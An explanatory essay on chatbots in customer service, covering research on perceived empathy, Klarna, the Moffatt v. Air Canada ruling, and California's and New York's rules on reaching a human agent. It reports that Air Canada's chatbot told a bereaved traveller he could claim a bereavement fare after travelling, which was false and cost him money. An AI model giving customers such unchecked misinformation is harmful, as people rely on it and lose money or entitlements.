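A customer who has to ask about charges from an adult chat line may be relieved to type the question to a machine. Dorigoni and Giardino describe some evidence for this from earlier research, in which people often disclosed more sensitive information to automated therapists and health chatbots than to humans because they felt safer and feared stigma less.

People don't always feel less judged by a machine. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* compared people who believed they were discussing such beliefs with AI and people who believed they were talking to a human. Those who believed it was AI found the discussion slightly more threatening to their face, or public self-image (*d* = 0.24), and less neutral (*d* = 0.52). The researchers had expected the opposite, though they treated this part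 of the analysis as exploratory.

The two findings may be consistent if people like confessing an embarrassing fact to a machine that records it without comment, but resent being told by a machine that they are wrong. In that case, a chatbot would suit the customer with the chat-line charges as long as he accepts that he made the calls. If he denies making them and the chatbot produces the records, he might find it more galling than a person doing the same.

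### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

Companies often give chatbots a name, a face and a friendly manner. Crolic and colleagues reported in *Blame the Bot* (2022) that this can backfire. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot was more humanlike, while customers who weren't angry showed no such effect. The researchers suggested that people expect more of a humanlike chatbot, and that angry customers react badly when it falls short. The finding concerns satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as anger.

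The chatbots of that time were also much less capable than current ones. If the trouble came from disappointed expectations, an agent that can find the error and cancel the fee might not cause it, but one with a human name and a language model's fluency and no permission to change the account could make it worse.

More recent work has tended to examine what a machine should do after failing. *Who's Sorry Now* cites an experiment in which humanlike agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed outside circumstances. The paper's own participants weren't especially angry about the mistakes they read about, and their average agreement with statements about being angry and refusing to use the chatbot again was between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 7. However, they were only reading about a booking, and had not been threatened with debt collection.

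Dorigoni and Giardino have a theory similar to Crolic's. They propose an "authenticity valley", a sharp drop in how genuine a message seems when something that sounded human turns out not to be. Their results fit the idea but don't test it, because they never varied how humanlike the machine was. The florist's note also showed this drop, so it can occur even when the writer is human.

### Being questioned by a machine

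People can feel degraded by how a decision is made as well as by the decision itself. Fairness researchers use the term "interpersonal justice" for whether people feel they were treated politely and with respect. An automated agent that asks the widow to prove her husband's death could leave her feeling disrespected even if it then closed the account.

In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 participants with some experience of research interviews each led an interview while a colleague occasionally asked a question written by GPT-4o. The researchers revealed the source of these questions afterwards. One participant objected to machines questioning people at all, calling it "very impolite and disrespectful", and complained that automated interviews move on when the time is up, whether or not the person has finished.

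That participant also compared them with automated customer service that works only for people who know the right keywords, and thought this discriminated against those who don't understand the technology. The complaint applies more to scripted chatbots than to language models, which can usually cope with whatever words a customer chooses. Another participant saw an advantage in machines, because people have more reason to ignore a machine when it says something wrong, whereas a human interviewer who does so seems careless.

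These remarks are interviewers' guesses about how other people would feel. Nobody in the study was being assessed, and a researcher played the person answering the questions. The remarks are mainly useful for showing what an experiment should measure. Experimenters could have a person and a machine ask for the same proof of death in the same words, then compare how humiliated people felt.

### Whether people need acknowledgement from a person

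These experiments give some support to van der Rijt and colleagues' argument that only sincere acknowledgement has value. People value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. The difference is mainly in caring and sharing feelings, which seem to require someone who feels something. Given the choice, most people ask a human more often than not. They also tend to hold humans responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, or at least not the chatbot itself.

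But people rate acknowledgement from a machine far higher than we would expect if it were worthless. They do rate it lower (*d* = 0.34), but participants in the experiment by Yin and colleagues felt about as heard by an openly labelled AI system as by an untrained person. The florist's result is also some evidence against the view that a human author is enough. For ordinary mistakes, people wanted an explanation more than a display of feeling.

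A defender of the argument could reply that almost none of these people had been wronged. They wanted comfort for a misfortune or were reading about someone else's trouble, and comfort may work without anybody admitting fault. Researchers could begin to fill this serious gap in the evidence by withholding part of the payment they had promised participants, then giving them the missing money and identical apologies. Half would learn that the apology came from the person responsible, and half that it came from an automated agent. The researchers would then compare how many in each group still wanted to complain.

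### Feeling respected and being respected

Even that experiment would measure only how people felt, and people can feel respected when they are not. Rubin and colleagues told some participants that another person was writing to them. Those participants found more warmth in the reply than the AI group did, but no such person existed. They had described something that mattered to them, and they were mistaken in feeling that someone had taken the trouble to answer. A company could produce the same feeling in the widow by signing its chatbot's messages with a human name.

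A sincere human reply can be mistaken for a machine's. Rubin and colleagues also found that people thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected AI had helped with it. Suppose a representative reads the whole file, cancels the fee and spends 20 minutes writing the widow an apology that he means. Because the message is courteous and has no spelling mistakes, she assumes it came from a chatbot and deletes it.

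## Customer service in use and the right to reach a person

People in an experiment can leave after rating a reply, but debt collectors are still pursuing the widow, so it matters more to her how often automated agents settle billing disputes.

When New York City proposed rules for automated customer service in October 2026, its announcement relied on research by the consultancy Gartner. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports that chatbots in that research resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The figures come from a survey of 497 customers that Gartner ran between December 2022 and February 2023 and published that June. ChatGPT was a few weeks old when the survey began, and few companies had connected a language model to their customers' accounts, so the 17% mostly reflects the performance of scripted chatbots.

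The gap between returns and billing disputes may have changed less than the rates themselves. A return follows a fixed procedure, and the company has usually agreed in advance to accept it. In a billing dispute, the customer says the company is wrong, and someone has to check the record and refund her. A language model can check the record, but it can decide in her favour only if the company lets it.

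Even the older chatbots were widely used. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) found that the ten largest commercial banks all used them, and cited an estimate that 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

Good public figures on how often customers ask to be handed over to a person are hard to find, but surveys record what people say they would do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than deal with an AI assistant at once, but fewer than a third of those people said they would wait more than five minutes.

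Companies' own resolution rates can also be misleading. If a company counts every chat that ends without a handover to a person as resolved, it counts the widow's case as resolved even if she gives up and pays the fee.

### Klarna's move to automation and partial return to staff

The best-known case of large-scale automation is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human representatives, that they finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

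These are all the company's own claims. The satisfaction comparison also isn't quite fair, because the chats an assistant can finish alone are probably easier than the ones left to staff.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He said Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person. Some commentators went too far in taking this as proof that the automation had failed. The assistant stayed in use, and later that year Klarna claimed that it was doing the work of more than 800 staff. The change that matters for the widow is that Klarna decided customers should have a good way to bypass the assistant.

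### Representatives with a model at their elbow

A company can also leave a person in charge of the conversation and use a language model to help him. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). In a software company's technical-support chats, a model suggested replies that representatives could use or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare representatives who had it with those who didn't yet, 5,172 in all.

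Representatives with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The gains went mainly to newer and less skilled representatives, who worked faster and better. The most experienced got slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

Customers were also more polite to representatives who had the tool and less likely to ask for a manager. People often ask for a manager when they think the representative can't or won't help, so the drop in requests is indirect evidence that more customers felt helped. It doesn't show whether they were responding to better wording or to quicker solutions. These customers needed help with software faults, and the result may not apply to someone calling about a death.

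The arrangement could still help the widow. It could prompt a nervous new representative to read the note from three weeks ago before he asks her anything, and he would remain free to depart from the suggested words. She would have more reason to worry if the company treated the suggestions as a script. Suggestions based on what usually works may also pull an unusually tactful person back towards the average, and the small decline among the best representatives is a possible sign of this.

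### The bereaved traveller and the chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the events that followed.

The chatbot said a passenger who needed to travel at once, or who had already travelled, could claim the reduced fare by sending a refund form within 90 days. This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the website, which said the airline would not consider such requests after the journey.

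Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight home, and applied for the refund on 17 November.

Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails until February, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and confirmed having supplied the refund form and a death certificate. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out that it had linked to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

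The airline argued before the tribunal, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

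Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline relied on its contract terms too, but did not supply them. Rivers found it liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt, who had reasonably relied on the chatbot, lost money as a result. He added taxes and charges to the reduced fares and found that Moffatt had paid $650.88 more than that. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay $812.02.

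The chatbot's answer acknowledged that someone might be travelling because of a death and used the word "kindly", and nothing in the ruling suggests that it was rude. It failed in a more basic way, because a bereaved person made a decision based on information that nobody had checked. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case isn't evidence about language models in particular.

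Moffatt also reached people at Air Canada several times, and one of them admitted the error, but the airline did not remedy it. It then undid much of that admission by telling a tribunal that it was not responsible for what the chatbot wrote. A company can perhaps apologise through a machine if it stands by what the machine writes, but Air Canada's defence gives customers good reason not to count on that.

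The ruling does not bind other courts, and it deals with false information rather than how a customer is treated. If the chatbot had correctly refused the discount in a cheerful tone, Moffatt would have had no case.

### California's fifteen minutes

The tribunal held a company responsible for its chatbot, but it did not give customers a right to speak to a person. California has now created something close to that right with AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

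The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a business may not present a chatbot as human. If a reasonable customer would probably be misled, the business must also say clearly that the chatbot isn't human. During its business hours, it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu choice or a spoken request, on every customer service channel it uses.

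When a customer asks to speak to a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. After connecting her, it must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and her total waiting time under an hour.

A business acts in "good faith" if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one with sensible staffing plans doesn't break the law each time a customer waits for 20 minutes. Sending an email, web form or voicemail message doesn't start the waiting period. The law also excuses a business for emergencies, outages and other events beyond its control.

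The penalty can be up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and customers have no right to sue under it. National Law Review points out that they may still try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, using a violation as the basis for the claim.

Some of the exemptions cover organisations that bereaved people are likely to need help from. Hospitals are exempt even when they are writing about bills, so the law doesn't help a family trying to correct an error in a dead patient's account. Credit reporting agencies are exempt too. Telephone services that fall under the state's own telecommunications rules and comply with them are also exempt, so if the widow lived in California, the law might not apply to her telephone company.

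### The Chamber of Commerce and the executor on hold

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, originally wanted companies to connect a customer within five minutes. Government Technology reports that lobbyists asked at one point for up to an hour. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected in a letter that April, when the draft still had the five-minute limit and allowed only ten minutes on hold in total.

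CalChamber (2026) gives the example of a caller who says he is the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. Staff have to confirm the death, his identity and his legal authority, and grieving relatives often give incomplete information. Representatives put such callers on hold while they check. The Chamber argued that under a time limit, representatives would hurry, make mistakes, let fraudsters through and show customers less empathy.

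The Chamber also objected that telephone calls are not always safer or quicker than online tools, that inexperienced staff need time to ask their supervisors, and that some conversations could distress workers who had to take them without preparation. It predicted that companies would hire many people and pass the cost on to customers.

The point about executors was a good argument against a ten-minute limit, but it is weaker against the final law, which allows an hour of waiting, excuses reasonable misses and lets a company book an appointment instead. It also doesn't require companies without a telephone line to open one. The limit applies to waiting time, so a representative can talk to the widow for as long as she needs. The Chamber would presumably answer that every long conversation keeps somebody else in the queue. That is true, and it is why the law would cost money.

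Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute draft too rigid and argued that gaps in its enforcement undermined its purpose. In the Senate committee's analysis, the trade group InternetWorks warned that the bill would discourage companies from offering useful chatbots, since even a small one could trigger a duty to provide human staff. The final law applies to large companies' customer service whether or not they use a chatbot, so a company would gain little by removing one.

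### New York's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its own proposal on 20 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, it covers telephone menus and scripted chatbots as well as language models, and would require companies to disclose the automation at the start, whether or not anyone was likely to mistake it for a person.

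Under the New York proposal, customers would be able to reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button or saying a word. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that they would not have to go through more menus or justify the request. If nobody was free, or the queue was unreasonably long, the company would have to tell them another way to get help, such as a telephone number or a message service with a stated reply time. The company would also have to keep records of its automated conversations for at least three years. Fines would range from $525 to $3,500, and customers could receive compensation.

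Unlike California's law, the proposal also deals with bad answers. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) explains that a company could not advertise customer service and then repeatedly send people to menus that don't address their question, or give them irrelevant or erroneous information. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the city could not apply the rule to companies under federal jurisdiction, which include airlines, so it would probably not cover a case like Air Canada's chatbot.

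Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. That is a fair question, and the widow's case makes it harder to answer. If an agent cancelled her fee in 40 seconds but admitted nothing, the company would record the problem as solved, though she might still want to speak to someone. With a right to a person on request, nobody would have to decide whether the problem was solved.

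The proposal is not yet law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) still listed the chatbot rule as a proposal on 26 November. National Law Review gave the date of the public hearing as 19 November, while Legal 500 gave it on 30 October as 18 December.

### Comparable rights in Spain, the European Union and Colorado

Spain has gone further than California, where telephone customers may not have a right to reach a person. In December 2025 it passed a customer-service law covering large companies and suppliers of basic services, including telecommunications. These companies may not rely on answering machines alone, must let customers speak to a person, and must on average answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The law gave them a year to adapt.

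European Union law gives customers a right to reach a person only in some cases. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people can ask for human intervention when a company uses automation alone to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. A 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance gives customers a right to reach a person when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract. The AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

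Colorado's rules also focus on decisions more than conversations. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that people will be able to correct inaccurate data behind an adverse automated decision and request "meaningful human review" of it where commercially reasonable. Both rights would help the widow, whose trouble began when software ignored a fact on file and threatened her with debt collection. It isn't clear that the rules would cover a telephone bill, and a federal court has temporarily restricted their enforcement.

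### What these laws rest on

A right to reach a person could rest on dignity, on the argument that someone with a claim against a company is entitled to put it to a being who can recognise it. The right could also rest on service quality, because people sort out problems that chatbots don't.

The politicians mostly object to the quality of service. The Senate committee complains that chatbots waste time on problems a person could easily resolve in five minutes. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, speaks of stolen time, money and patience, and his commissioner, Samuel Levine, says companies have hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Jobs are also a concern, and the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026)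 names a communications workers' union as the California bill's sponsor. Zbur comes closest to an argument from dignity when he says, in the January announcement from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), that people deserve "a real human who can understand their situation".

If the case for a right to reach a person rests on quality of service, it weakens as automated agents improve. If an agent could correctly settle 95% of billing disputes, a legislator who had voted for the law because of the 17% would have little reason to keep it, but one who thought people with complaints were owed a human listener would have as much reason as before.

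The wording of the rules is closer to the idea of dignity than the speeches are. In both California and New York, a customer can ask for a person because she wants one, without having to prove that the chatbot failed her. Whether or not a machine could respect her, this leaves her in charge of her own complaint, much as Feinberg thought a person with a claim should be.

The exemptions are harder to square with dignity, because a person has the same standing when she deals with a hospital or a company that takes in $400 million a year. Both limits may have good practical reasons, but those reasons are about cost. California's enforcement is also odd, because a prosecutor can act against a company that leaves the widow going round in circles, but the law gives her no claim of her own. In Feinberg's imaginary society, a sovereign similarly held all the rights. New York's compensation for customers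 comes closer to treating her as the person wronged, and a separate bill before the city council, the POWER Act, would let people sue.

People in experiments felt less heard once they knew that a machine had written to them, a drawback of the disclosure rules that legislators don't seem to have discussed. A company could therefore obey the law, improve its chatbot and still see its satisfaction scores fall. This is hardly a reason to hide from people that a machine wrote to them.

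### A representative who can't do anything

Suppose the law works, and the widow asks for a person and reaches a polite man 14 minutes later. He reads the note, sees what happened, and tells her that his system doesn't let him cancel fees on an account that isn't in her name.

National Law Review reports that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, questions whether the people customers reach under New York's proposal will solve their problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority. California's law is open to the same doubt, since it defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support, and doesn't require that person to be able to change anything.

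Talking to him does give her something, since he can understand that the fee was wrong and may be embarrassed enough to raise it with his supervisor. But she has also waited, probably told the story again, and learned that the company would let her talk to a person and still keep her money. A language model with permission to cancel the fee would have been more useful to her, and it isn't obvious that sending her to the man respects her dignity more.

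Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a dispute over what makes human review meaningful, including whether the test should be how independent and careful the review is or whether it changes the outcome. The second test would be a mistake, because a careful reviewer will often find that the company was right. But the reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome, because without it the review would have no effect.

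Companies could fix part of this without a new law. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* describes products that give the representative the whole conversation or access to the console the automated agent used. The widow would then not have to repeat herself, but California's law doesn't require companies to spare her that.

Giving representatives the authority to act is more difficult, because the Chamber of Commerce is right that fraudsters could pose as grieving relatives. Transferring a pension on a stranger's word could ruin somebody, but pausing a late fee and a debt-collection letter for a fortnight takes no money out of anyone's account, and the company can resume both if the caller was lying. A representative could be allowed to pause them for anyone who reports a death, while a colleague checks the certificate.
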